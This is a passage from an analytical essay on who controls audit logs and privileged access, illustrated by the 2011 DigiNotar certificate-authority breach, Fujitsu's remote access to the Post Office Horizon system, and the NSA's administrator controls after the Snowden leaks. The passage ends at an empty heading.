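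ONC defended its removals partly by arguing that features already common in the market would remain without a rule. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports the survey figure ONC used, that 99% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2024. The argument is only partly convincing for audit logs. Hospitals want logs for their privacy reviews, so vendors would presumably keep recording who opened which chart. It is less clear that a hospital's IT department would insist on software that reveals the department's own changes to the log.

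The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out on 28 October 2026 and removed 14 criteria instead of 34. It kept the audit-log criteria and the rest of the privacy and security group, but ONC intends to return to its approach to privacy and security in future rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

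## DigiNotar: administrator rights over the certificate servers and their logs

In July 2011, an intruder obtained administrator rights at DigiNotar, a Dutch company. The logs on two servers then stopped for hours at a time.

DigiNotar was a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for identities on the internet. When someone opens a banking site, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The CA has signed this file with its secret key. The browser accepts the signature because the CA is on its list of trusted authorities. That list had about 600 entries, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Any CA on the list can vouch for any site, so an attacker who gets one of them to sign a false certificate for google.com, and can also redirect users' traffic, can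 pose as Google and read what they send.

A CA can revoke a false certificate by declaring its serial number invalid, but only if it knows the certificate exists. A complete log of issued certificates lets the CA revoke the false ones after a break-in and keep the rest. If the log is incomplete, nobody can tell how many false certificates are still in use, and the safe course is to stop trusting any of that CA's certificates.

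### Role rules for certificate authorities

The US government wrote a protection profile for CA software in 2001, covering what it called certificate issuing and management components (CIMC). It describes four roles. Administrators install the software, manage accounts and set what the software audits. Operators make backups, Officers approve certificates, and Auditors view and maintain the logs. At the profile's higher security levels, nobody may be both an Administrator and an Auditor. This is close to the separation Gligor wanted, although the Administrator still decides what goes into the log. The profile is a product specification and did not bind DigiNotar, a Dutch company.

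The rules that did apply came from ETSI, a European standards body. Its TS 101 456 covered "qualified" certificates, which people use to make electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. TS 102 042 covered other certificates, including extended validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA checks a website's owner more thoroughly. Both required CAs to appoint people to "trusted roles" as security officers, system administrators, system operators and system auditors, whose job was to read the archives and logs. CAs also had to keep logs so that they were hard to delete or destroy, but the standards let each CA choose the method and did not require a separate log server.

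In the summer of 2011, the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers, had rules only for EV certificates. Its general rules took effect the following year.

PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system complied with both ETSI standards. The certificate was valid from November 2010 to November 2013, subject to yearly audits. ECP.NL (2008), the owner of the Dutch certification scheme, had already listed the firm as DigiNotar's certifier in its published register. Browser makers also relied on the certificate. Wilson (2011), who kept the list of CAs that Mozilla's Firefox browser accepted, noted after the breach that the ETSI certificate had counted as both DigiNotar's general audit and its EV audit.

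An earlier audit report on DigiNotar's EV certificates, which de Bruijn (2008) signed for PricewaterhouseCoopers, included the routine warning that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected" because all controls have limits. The warning proved accurate at DigiNotar.

### How the intruder reached the servers

Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the breach from 30 August 2011, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, its final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes an issuing procedure that required several people. After two people had approved a request, an employee in a separate room processed it and the CA software signed the certificate. The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard and enter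 a PIN. Entering the server room required a hand scan, another PIN and passage through a pair of interlocking doors.

These controls restricted people who used the normal procedure or walked into the building. Administrators, however, managed the servers over the network from their own workstations. Many signing keys were also always active, because the software needed them to regularly publish signed lists of revoked certificates. While a key was active, anyone who controlled the server could get a certificate signed without a second person or a smartcard.

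On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. A configuration file on one of them contained a password for a database in the office network. The intruder got into that database server the same day, probably with this password, and by 1 July had reached the protected part of the network where the CA servers were.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, explains why the intruder could control all the certificate authority (CA) servers. They belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines that share a set of accounts, so one username and password gave access to every server. The password was weak enough for a program to find by trying combinations. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. They listed individual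 traces of the intruder on six, and the other two were in the same domain.

On the server for qualified and government certificates, the intruder was using domain administrator rights by 1:48 a.m. local time on 2 July. The logging service stopped at 2:13 and did not resume until 10:12. Hoogstraaten and colleagues presumed that the intruder had stopped it. About ten minutes after logging stopped, the files through which the server communicated with the hardware security module were changed. The investigators found that the files' contents matched the manufacturer's originals, but the intruder could have altered them and later put the originals back.

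The intruder first succeeded in issuing certificates on 10 July, 85 from one server and 198 from another. The second server's logging service stopped at 1:41 the next morning, and its next log file began six and a half hours later. That server issued 124 more false certificates on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July. The names on the certificates included Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

### 531 certificates, at least

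The CA software's logging service ran on servers the intruder controlled, so the intruder could have tampered with its records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found 531 false certificates in the logs but only 332 of them in the servers' certificate databases, and concluded that someone had deleted database records. A member of the public posted one of the missing certificates online, which left 198 that investigators knew only from log entries. The databases contained none of the 184 certificates that the logs attributed to Public CA 2025, one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities.

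The log entries for those 198 certificates were of limited use because the software did not log serial numbers, which a CA needs to revoke a certificate. In other database files, some of which they had recovered after deletion, investigators found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Of these, 203 came from the server where the 198 certificates were missing. Many of them probably belong to those certificates, but no field connected the two lists. The other 33 came from three servers whose logs showed no false certificates. They might have come from software errors, abandoned requests, or certificates whose log entries the intruder had removed.

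Even among the certificates that the logs recorded, the count of false ones depended on how suspicious the names looked. A false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch business would not have stood out, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues called their list of 531 non-exhaustive.

The software signed blocks of each log file so that a later check could detect tampering. A DigiNotar employee ran the check, and two files failed. At least one of the failures has an innocent explanation. Staff had found the server issuing false certificates on 20 July and shut it down, so the log ended abruptly. The files that passed may still be incomplete. Hoogstraaten and colleagues described how an intruder might have copied the database and logs, issued some certificates, and then restored the copies. The restored logs would presumably still have valid signatures but no record of what happened in between.

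Fox-IT became more cautious about clean logs between its two reports. In September 2011, after less than a week's work, Prins wrote that there was no indication of more than 531 false certificates. He also reported that the logs on the server for qualified and government certificates passed the check and showed no sign of deleted entries, although he could not rule out false certificates there. By the final report, investigators had found the eight-hour gap on that server. They wrote that suspicious log entries on any CA server could support only inconclusive observations, and that their absence proved nothing.

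An intruder has an obvious reason to delete evidence and much less reason to invent it, so a log entry for a false Google certificate probably means that the server issued one, though someone with administrator rights could have forged the entry. If the log has no such entry, the server may have been untouched, or the intruder may have deleted the entry.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar's certificates on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted them followed. The company was bankrupt by 20 September. According to ENISA, browser makers removed DigiNotar because the record of false certificates was missing, so nobody could revoke them one by one.

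Hoogstraaten and colleagues made an exception for the certificate authority that served card payments in shops. DigiNotar said that this authority's smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion, so its signing key was never active during that time. This was the company's own account, but it concerned a physical object that the intruder could not reach over the network. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the smartcards for its other authorities, and a handwritten register might have ruled out misuse of some of those too.

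### The records that helped

DigiNotar first discovered the false certificates after staff repaired a routine test on 19 July. The test compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office customer records, and it revealed certificates that no customer had ordered. DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates by 27 July and thought it had contained the damage. But it could find only certificates that were still in its databases, and the intruder's Google certificate was no longer there.

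That certificate was discovered on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. DigiNotar was on Chrome's trusted list, but the browser had an additional check for Google's own sites and rejected the certificate.

The log of DigiNotar's certificate-status service then showed how widely the attacker had used the false Google certificate. Many browsers check with the CA that a certificate is still valid when they encounter it, and the service records the certificate's serial number and the requester's IP address. Between 30 July and 29 August, the service received 654,313 requests about the false certificate from 298,140 addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the remaining addresses that investigators sampled belonged to services that relay other people's traffic.

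Requests from the victims' browsers created these entries, so the intruder could not prevent them by cleaning the CA servers. Most of the requests also came after 24 July, the date of the intruder's last known activity in DigiNotar's network. The status log contained four other unfamiliar serial numbers that appeared in none of the CA databases Fox-IT recovered. However, the log was not a complete record of victims, because some browsers never check a certificate's status and, as ENISA pointed out, attackers can block or fake the requests.

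Until 1 September, the service also returned "good" when browsers queried the unknown certificates. The technical standard of the time prescribed this response for any serial number that had not been revoked, including numbers the CA had no record of. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service to reject every serial number missing from the back-office records. This protected users whose browsers queried the service, and nobody had to reconstruct what the intruder had deleted.

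The firewall logs provided much of the evidence about the intruder's route. The firewall controlled traffic between parts of the network and stored its logs on a separate management server, which Fox-IT did not identify as compromised. The almost 113 million entries for June and July show a workstation in the protected network probing other machines early on 1 July. The firewall did not normally record traffic within one part of the network, but it recorded this probing because the intruder had probed the firewall too. Investigators did not fully verify the integrity of these logs. They are stronger evidence than the CA logs mainly because there is no sign that the intruder ever controlled the server that held them.

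Another useful log came from a server abroad that the intruder had used as a relay. It showed connections from an Iranian address that had also contacted one of DigiNotar's web servers directly, apparently because the intruder forgot to use one. The intruder corrected the mistake within five seconds, but the web server had already recorded the address.

The web server's logs from before 11 July were missing. DigiNotar thought one of its administrators had probably looked at them briefly, seen nothing unusual, and deleted them because the disk was full. The deletion may have been innocent, but it destroyed evidence just as deletion by an intruder would have. Investigators recovered 1,583 relevant entries by searching the whole disk for fragments of text.

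DigiNotar had a central log server, which stored logs from its web servers' load balancer, but these contained nothing relevant to the break-in. The company did not send the server logs from its CA software or its hardware security module. The module's manufacturer recommended a separate log server because the module lost its logs whenever it was switched off. Someone had switched it off before Fox-IT arrived, so its logs were lost.

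### An outsider with an administrator's powers

The intruder was an outsider but had all the powers of DigiNotar's domain administrator account, including power over the logs, like the clandestine user in Anderson's 1980 report. The audit trail was therefore no better protected against outsiders than against DigiNotar's own administrators.

Appointing a system auditor, as the ETSI standards required, could not have prevented this if the auditor's account was in the same Windows domain, because the domain administrator would have dominated the auditor's role in Gligor's sense. Moving the logs to another server in that domain would have had the same weakness.

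Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommended separating important logging services from the systems they record, if necessary with a unidirectional gateway, which passes data in one direction only. A CA server could then send records to the log server, but nobody could use the connection to change them. They also advised CAs to assign tasks with competing aims to different people, so that a system administrator, for example, would not also run the firewall. They presented these as general lessons and did not claim that DigiNotar had neglected each of them.

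On the night of 10 July, a separate log server would have received the entries for 198 false certificates before the logging service stopped at 1:41. It could also have alerted someone when the entries stopped arriving. But DigiNotar still could not have revoked the certificates from those entries alone, because the software did not include serial numbers in them.

### What the rules say now

The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates on 14 September 2011. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reports that OPTA found the company had broken Dutch law and quite a few points of TS 101 456. OPTA rejected an objection from the bankruptcy receiver in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*. The Rotterdam district court upheld the decision and found that DigiNotar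 no longer had adequate security against forged qualified certificates (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013).

DigiNotar had a valid certificate of compliance with a standard that required logs to be hard to destroy, but anyone with the domain password controlled its most important logs. ENISA noted that yearly audits had not prevented insufficient logging, and suggested that audit schemes might need revision. It also criticised DigiNotar for not reporting the break-in promptly. From 2016, EU law required such companies to report serious breaches within 24 hours.

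The rules on roles changed less. ETSI's later standards keep the four trusted roles and the general requirement that logs be hard to delete. The CA/Browser Forum's network security requirements, introduced in January 2013 and revised since, require CAs to define trusted roles, separate duties between them and monitor the integrity of their logging. Each CA still decides which duties to separate, so the rules do not clearly prevent a certificate server's administrator from also controlling its logs.

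The larger change in log custody came from browser makers. After the breach, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, under which CAs submit website certificates to append-only public logs run by other organisations. Anyone can search these logs for certificates in their own name. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates from publicly trusted CAs unless they come with signed proof of submission to such logs. An intruder at a CA can still issue a false Google certificate and delete the CA's own record of it, but Chrome will reject the certificate unless it has been submitted to the public logs, where Google can find it.

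Certificate Transparency covers website certificates, not the qualified certificates that people use for legal signatures. It also records only the certificates. The CA still holds the record of who logged in to the server, approved the request or stopped the logging service.

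## The Post Office Horizon system: support staff whose own actions were poorly recorded

Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, kept no log of its privileged users for roughly its first nine years. DigiNotar's investigators, by contrast, lacked evidence because an intruder had stopped logs and deleted records.

Horizon records sales, payments and stock at post office branches and calculates how much cash each branch should hold. The Post Office began installing it in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002, according to the first volume of the final report of the statutory Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). ICL, now part of the technology firm Fujitsu, built the system, and Fujitsu ran it under contract. The subpostmasters who ran the branches also worked under contract. If a branch held less cash than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster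 responsible.

Some managers repaid money that had never been missing, and others were taken to court. The inquiry put the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at about 1,000 (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). By 30 September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

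The most detailed findings on what Fujitsu's staff could do come from *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case in which 555 branch managers sued the Post Office. The High Court ruled on the computer system in December 2019, in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), after hearing from Fujitsu employees as witnesses for the Post Office and from an IT expert for each side.

### From a shortfall to a debt

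Branches accounted to the Post Office every four or five weeks. The manager counted the cash and stock and entered the totals, and Horizon compared them with its own figures. Managers had to make up a cash shortfall of less than £150 from their own money. They could pay a larger shortfall immediately or "settle centrally", which Fraser explained as asking for time to pay. Horizon had no function for recording a dispute. A manager who thought the figure was wrong had to call a helpline, and still had to complete the accounts using Horizon's figures before the branch could trade in the next period.

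In September 2005 the branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk was £6,414.46 short. Some transactions did not appear on the system after branch staff entered them, so the staff entered them again. A Post Office manager who visited the branch attributed nearly all of the shortage to bank deposits and to transfers of cash or stock within the branch. Post Office staff were willing to move the deposits out of the branch's debt if the bank confirmed the duplication. They refused to do the same for the transfers, which would not receive an outside correction.

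The fault was a bug in Horizon. When the manager reported similar trouble in January 2006, the helpdesk told him there was no system problem, although Fujitsu staff had noted internally the previous November that they presumed the cause was software. In February Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote to colleagues that the problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu distributed a fix in March 2006.

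Fujitsu's instructions for this bug were to restart the affected counter first. If that failed, Fujitsu's support centre could rebuild the counter's store of transaction messages. Support staff therefore sometimes needed to alter or rebuild the records that the Post Office used to hold branch managers to account.

### What Fujitsu's staff could change

Fujitsu described four levels of support in its evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). Branch managers reported problems to the first level, and the Software Support Centre (SSC) did most of the third-level work. The two experts in the civil case, Coyne for the branch managers and Worden for the Post Office, agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access to do this work.

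The first version of the system, now called Legacy Horizon, kept transactions in message stores, with copies on central servers. Horizon Online replaced it in 2010. Fujitsu (2024) told the inquiry that the main technical change was that counters now sent transactions directly to a central branch database in the data centre. Fujitsu had direct access to the data in both versions.

Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in branch accounts. They could also rebuild a branch's data and install fixes that affected it. All of this was possible without the branch manager's knowledge or consent. He listed four kinds of access that allowed it:

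- the SSC's own role, with various support tools
- a role called APPSUP
- privileged user rights
- database administration rights

A Fujitsu witness, Godeseth, also mentioned colleagues in Ireland who had very deep access to the system under a role called "UNIX user". He mentioned them so late in his evidence that neither side pursued the point. Fraser could not tell whether his list already included them, but said they should be added if it did not.

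APPSUP was the most troubling of these roles. The experts agreed that anyone who had it could "pretty much do whatever they wanted". Everyone in the SSC had it for many years, even though Fujitsu's internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to have it.

An inserted transaction could also look like the branch manager's own work. Before the trial, the parties disagreed about whether a manager could have recognised one by a counter number above 32. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer, gave evidence for the branch managers that staff could insert transactions without such a number. Fujitsu's witnesses had accepted his account by the time they appeared in court, and Godeseth confirmed that such a transaction would appear to be the branch manager's. In Gligor's terms, the support staff dominated the branch manager's role.

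The Post Office itself had a much more limited power. Someone using its Global User role could insert transactions without the branch manager's consent, but only while physically in the branch, where the manager or an assistant would probably notice a visitor at the counter.

### What the logs recorded

Fujitsu's privileged user logs improved in two steps, both of them late.

| Period | What the logs recorded about privileged users |
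|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Nothing, because the logs did not exist |
| 2009 to July 2015 | When each user logged on and off |
| After July 2015 | More than that, but too little to be useful evidence of remote access |

A log that records only when engineers were connected cannot show whether an engineer restarted a stuck program or reduced a branch's cash by £2,000. It may help to rule out a change by support staff if nobody was connected at the time, but such gaps will be uncommon on a national system with daily support work.

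Coyne counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019. Worden thought this was consistent with his own review of the logs, and equated it to about one person using the role each working day. The figure does not show how many of those people changed a branch's accounts. Fujitsu's witnesses said the role was used for support, but they gave very little detail about why the work regularly required such a powerful role, and they had not reviewed the logs closely themselves.

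Fraser's own estimate was about once a day over the life of the system, as far as records existed. For the years before 2009 this is an extrapolation, because there were no privileged user logs to count. He considered the question very simple and treated the experts' inability to answer it as further evidence that Fujitsu's records were inadequate.

Fujitsu also had a set of change records called OCPs, some of which documented remote alterations to branch data. Fraser described the process as piecemeal. Staff issued a significant proportion of the OCPs after making the change, and in many cases the person who raised the OCP was also supposed to monitor the work, which separation of duty would have ruled out. An honest engineer's OCP could still be useful years later, but a dishonest engineer could make a change without writing one, and the system's own logs would not have exposed the omission.

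Ernst & Young, the Post Office's external auditor, raised concerns about the control of these roles in its 2011 audit, long before the trial. According to Fraser, the audit recorded deficiencies that already existed, and nobody corrected them promptly. The roles, APPSUP in particular, were still not properly controlled after the audit. The logs recorded only log-ons and log-offs for another four years, and Fraser thought the problems with reporting and control were fixed only in about 2017.

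The judge did not decide who at the Post Office knew what about Horizon, or when. But the company's own auditor raised the concerns eight years before the judgment, so the weakness could be discovered without any evidence that a branch manager would have had to go to court to obtain.

### The archive of branch transactions

Horizon also had an archive of what happened at the counters, which is easy to confuse with a log of support staff's actions, especially because the word "audit" had several meanings. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) distinguishes them. Post Office employees called auditors visited branches to count cash and stock. Ernst & Young audited the company, and others checked that Horizon complied with various standards. "Audit data" meant the archived record of branch transactions.

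This archive contained the only record of the keys staff pressed in a branch. The Post Office could not open it directly and had to request the data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for supplying it.

The archive could help to establish which transactions Horizon had recorded for a branch, but establishing whether a Fujitsu engineer had been responsible for one of them required the privileged user logs. If an engineer inserted a transaction that looked like the branch manager's and the archive stored it, protecting the archive against later changes would simply preserve the misleading entry.

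A well-protected archive is more useful when someone alters a figure in the live database after the archive has received the original, because the two copies will then disagree. A similar comparison with back-office records exposed DigiNotar's false certificates. But somebody has to request the archived data, compare it with the live data and consider whether someone altered the figure. Even then, a mismatch shows only that the figure changed, and the investigator needs the log of support staff's actions to find out who changed it.

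The archive's entries also had gaps and duplicates, which Fraser listed among the failures that the trial had demonstrated. These faults made the archive a less reliable record of the counters, but repairing them would not have added any information about what Fujitsu's staff did.

### The argument in court

The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause of a shortfall. It blamed the branch managers' losses on carelessness, mistakes or crime. In July 2016 its solicitors wrote that investigations had "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct in branches". At the trial its counsel suggested to Coyne that a branch manager was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money in the branch accounts because of a Horizon bug. Coyne and Fraser both disagreed.

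Much of the argument about remote access before and early in the trial concerned the Balancing Transaction tool, which let Fujitsu insert a transaction into a branch's accounts. Its one documented use had the branch manager's consent. If the tool had been the only means of remote access, the Post Office would have had a fairly good answer, because a tool used once and with permission could hardly explain hundreds of disputed shortfalls.

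Fraser called the tool a sideshow. The messages staff had inserted showed that they had used it on numerous other occasions, and outside its original design. More importantly, people with APPSUP and the other powerful roles could do far more without it. Fraser accepted that permission controls existed but found them inadequate, and the roles very broad, widely available and "effectively unaudited". Even Worden, the Post Office's expert, thought the number of people who could create a balancing transaction seemed high.

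Worden's better argument was that the Post Office could catch errors, whatever their cause, by checking Horizon against outside records. It compared Horizon's data with data from clients such as banks, and issued a "transaction correction" when the two differed. It had issued more than 100,000 of these every year since 2006. Fraser rejected them as evidence of Horizon's robustness because Post Office staff created them manually, outside the system. He also saw their number as a sign of risk.

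They were still a valuable check, since no Fujitsu engineer could rewrite a bank's records by changing Horizon's. But they covered only transactions that were also recorded elsewhere. At Callendar Square, the bank could confirm the duplicated deposits, but no outside party could confirm the duplicated transfers. The Post Office, which was claiming the money, also decided whether to issue a correction.

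Fraser concluded that Fujitsu's powers could materially affect the reliability of branch accounts, and on some occasions had. He found that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the confidence the Post Office routinely expressed in Horizon Online was unjustified for the years before 2017. He did not accuse any support engineer of theft in his answers on remote access, and he left the cause of each claimant's losses for later decisions. He also gave no figure for how many shortfalls came from support work and how many from ordinary bugs, and the records were probably too thin for anyone to produce one.

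### What a branch manager could prove

Suppose that in 2007 a support engineer repairing a fault inserts a transaction that makes a branch appear £2,000 short. The manager discovers the shortfall at the end of the trading period. She can print her transaction log on a till roll, but the printout is extremely long for a busy branch, and Horizon makes the log available for only a few weeks (42 days at first, later 60). Even if she finds the entry, it looks like her own or her assistant's.

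She calls the helpline and says that nobody in the branch entered it. To test her claim, someone would have to check what Fujitsu's staff were doing in the system at the time. No privileged user log exists for 2007. The engineer may have written an OCP, but Fujitsu would hold it, and she has no reason to know that such records exist. The archived data will not resolve the question either if it contains the same entry in the same form.

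The subpostmistress would face the same difficulty if a bug had caused the loss and no engineer had touched her accounts. Neither she nor the Post Office could rule out a remote change, so the Post Office's claim that nobody else had altered the figures would depend on Fujitsu's word.

Fujitsu had an unusually strong position in such disputes because it ran Horizon, employed the people with privileged access, kept the archive and diagnosed faults. The experts agreed that the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to find out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fujitsu employees also gave evidence in court against branch managers, as Chambers did in a civil case in 2007. According to Computer Weekly, Fraser said before handing down the judgment that he had "very grave concerns" about whether Fujitsu employees had told other courts the truth about known bugs.

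Seema Misra, one of the convicted managers, ran the West Byfleet branch. The Court of Appeal later quashed her conviction. In a March 2010 email, Jenkins, of Fujitsu, concluded that the Callendar Square bug was not relevant to her branch. Someone had checked the branch's system events from June 2005 to the end of 2009 and found no sign of it, and Fujitsu had corrected the bug before December 2006, when the detailed transaction logs obtained for her case began.

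Those checks were reasonable for one known bug, but they could not show whether a support engineer had changed the branch's accounts. The transaction logs ran from December 2006 to December 2007, at least a year before Fujitsu had any privileged user logs. A defence lawyer who asked for the log of Fujitsu's own activity therefore could not have obtained one, however cooperative Fujitsu was. The lack of a log is not evidence that an engineer interfered at West Byfleet.

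Even Fujitsu's figure for how many branches the bug affected depended on what an employee had chosen to write down. Godeseth said in his witness statement that Fujitsu had used event logs to establish that 30 branches were affected. He corrected this in court, because the number came from a spreadsheet that Chambers had compiled. She described the 30 in her notes as "the majority" of the cases that reached Fujitsu's incident records, and many other branches had experienced similar events. The Post Office's solicitors wrote as late as January 2019 that the bug was known to have affected only one branch.

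A separate audit administrator at Fujitsu could have narrowed these gaps by recording each privileged session in detail and keeping the records out of reach of the SSC's engineers. But the administrator and the engineers would both still have answered to Fujitsu, which had a contract to protect. Branch managers also needed a right, lasting more than 60 days, to see the entries about their own branches.

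### The public inquiry

The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to branch managers and their compensation. But it also finds that employees of both companies knew that Horizon Online could show false gains and losses. On Legacy Horizon, Payne quotes the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, as concluding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

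Fraser found that the present version of Horizon, introduced in 2017, was far more robust than its predecessors, partly because the control and logging of privileged access seemed to have improved by then. Williams began with a similar assumption, but he wrote in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* to the first volume that it might no longer be wholly justified. He left his reasons for a later volume, so it is not yet clear whether they include privileged access.

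Volumes 2 to 6 will cover the history of Horizon from its beginnings and should contain any detailed findings by the inquiry on remote access. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the work was still some months from completion and that he would publish the five volumes together. He was sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a right to respond first. As of November 2026, the inquiry had published only the first volume.

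## The NSA's controls on its own system administrators after 2013

The NSA's computer security centre published Gligor's guide in 1989. In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor and former system administrator at the agency, had copied and taken abroad. The agency then had to work out what he had copied, but its records were incomplete.

### What Snowden's job let him do

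The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's redacted *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). From early 2012 Snowden worked for Dell as a system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he often moved large numbers of files between servers. According to the committee, he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, using two programs that the agency kept on its classified networks for administrators. He also used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives, and asked several colleagues for their security credentials so that he could open files he couldn't access from his own account.

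Bulk transfers were part of Snowden's job, so his copying set off no alerts. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

Snowden still had to get the files off the network. The site was replacing desktop computers with terminals that only displayed a virtual desktop running on a server. In August 2012 he asked for an ordinary desktop computer that had its own hard drive but ran the virtual desktop. The committee wrote that he knew the agency logged everything users did on ordinary desktops "while connected to the network". The next part is redacted, but this wording suggests that the logging missed what the machine did offline. The committee found no evidence that the agency had known about this weakness.

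In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, with access to more documents. His new desk had no hybrid machine, so he went back to his old building after hours to copy files. He flew to Hong Kong in May.

### What the agency could reconstruct

In August 2013, unnamed officials told the Associated Press that Snowden had deleted or bypassed the logs that would have shown what he viewed or downloaded. An NSA spokeswoman would not say whether he had found a way to take documents without the agency knowing (*Edward Snowden's digital maneuvers still stumping U.S. government*, Associated Press via CBS News).

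If Snowden deleted logs, a separate audit administrator with sole control of them might have saved them, but that administrator would have had nothing to protect if he worked where the agency recorded nothing. The released parts of the House review describe only the second case. They also mention forensic work that helped the agency reconstruct his methods, but the details are redacted.

By December 2013, investigators had concluded that they might never know everything Edward Snowden took, according to Peralta (2013), an NPR summary of *New York Times* reporting. The Hawaii site had not yet received a system that would have alerted supervisors that he was opening large numbers of secret documents. He had also used other employees' credentials, so even a complete log could have attributed some of his actions to the wrong person.

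Snowden is usually said to have taken about 1.5 million documents. The House review states that he "removed" that many, not counting another 374,000 that were blank. But emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) quotes the journalist Charlie Savage, who wrote that investigators had established only that Snowden "touched" about 1.5 million files, essentially those his search program had indexed. In Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take*, the author James Bamford thought the figure was probably realistic but stressed that it was an estimate.

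Snowden told Bamford, in an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014), that he had deliberately left a trail so that investigators could tell the files he copied from those he had only touched. He said he wanted the agency to see that he was a whistleblower and not a spy, but he believed its investigators had missed the clues and reported every file he had touched. His account is self-serving and hard to check, and a suspect who chooses what trail to leave can omit whatever he wants to hide.

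Snowden also called the House review "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), and Barton Gellman, a journalist who had reported on the leaked documents, criticised it. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden, his co-workers or his supervisors. For the co-workers and supervisors, they relied on officials who had read reports of earlier interviews. The review's account of the NSA's machines and networks rests largely on agency documents and is probably more reliable than its account of Snowden's character.

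Because nobody could say which documents had reached a foreign government, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million to establish the worst possible damage.

### The agency's response

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, according to The Washington Times (2013). He planned to cut their number by 90%. He also promised a "two-man rule" and, Rappler reported, ways to track what administrators were doing and taking.

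Officials used the term "two-man rule" for several different controls:

- In the version that Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes from the New York Times, the agency would make a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information.
- Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, said administrators would have to work with a colleague when accessing certain intelligence, according to Fox News' *US defense official*.
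- Alexander also said that two people would have to enter server rooms together. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a report in which he gave the number of sites to fix as about 15,000.

The server-room rule would have done little to stop Snowden, who copied files over the network from his desk. DigiNotar's hand scanner and interlocking doors had the same limitation. The House committee thought a fourth version, requiring two people to transfer data to removable media such as USB drives, was one of several simple measures that would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took.

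### How a two-person rule differs from an audit administrator

Suppose an administrator wants to copy 10,000 files to a USB drive. Under a two-person rule, a colleague must agree before the copying can start. With a separate audit administrator, the copying goes ahead, but a record of it goes to someone who can read it and ask questions, and whom the system administrator cannot overrule. The two-person rule protects secrets better, because an agency cannot take back a document once it has left the building, but an audit administrator is more useful for finding out afterwards what was taken.

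The second person in a two-person rule is usually another system administrator, since few other people would understand the request. That colleague may be too trusting. Snowden's fellow administrator asked about his full drive and got a plausible answer, and other colleagues gave him their credentials. An audit administrator can compare months of activity and is under less pressure to let a colleague finish a job. This helps only if somebody reads the records in time, and in Snowden's case there were about ten months between his first mass download and his flight to Hong Kong.

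Two-person control can also double personnel costs, by Schneier's estimate in *Protecting Against Leakers*. Alexander wanted two administrators for sensitive work while employing far fewer administrators overall. That would work only if the agency automated much of the work or greatly reduced the number of tasks that needed privileged access.

The two controls can also support each other. If the system logs who approved each transfer, an audit administrator can notice that the same two people always approve each other's requests. The paired logins that Gligor suggested for System Programmers would need a record that neither programmer controls.

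### The Inspector General's audit

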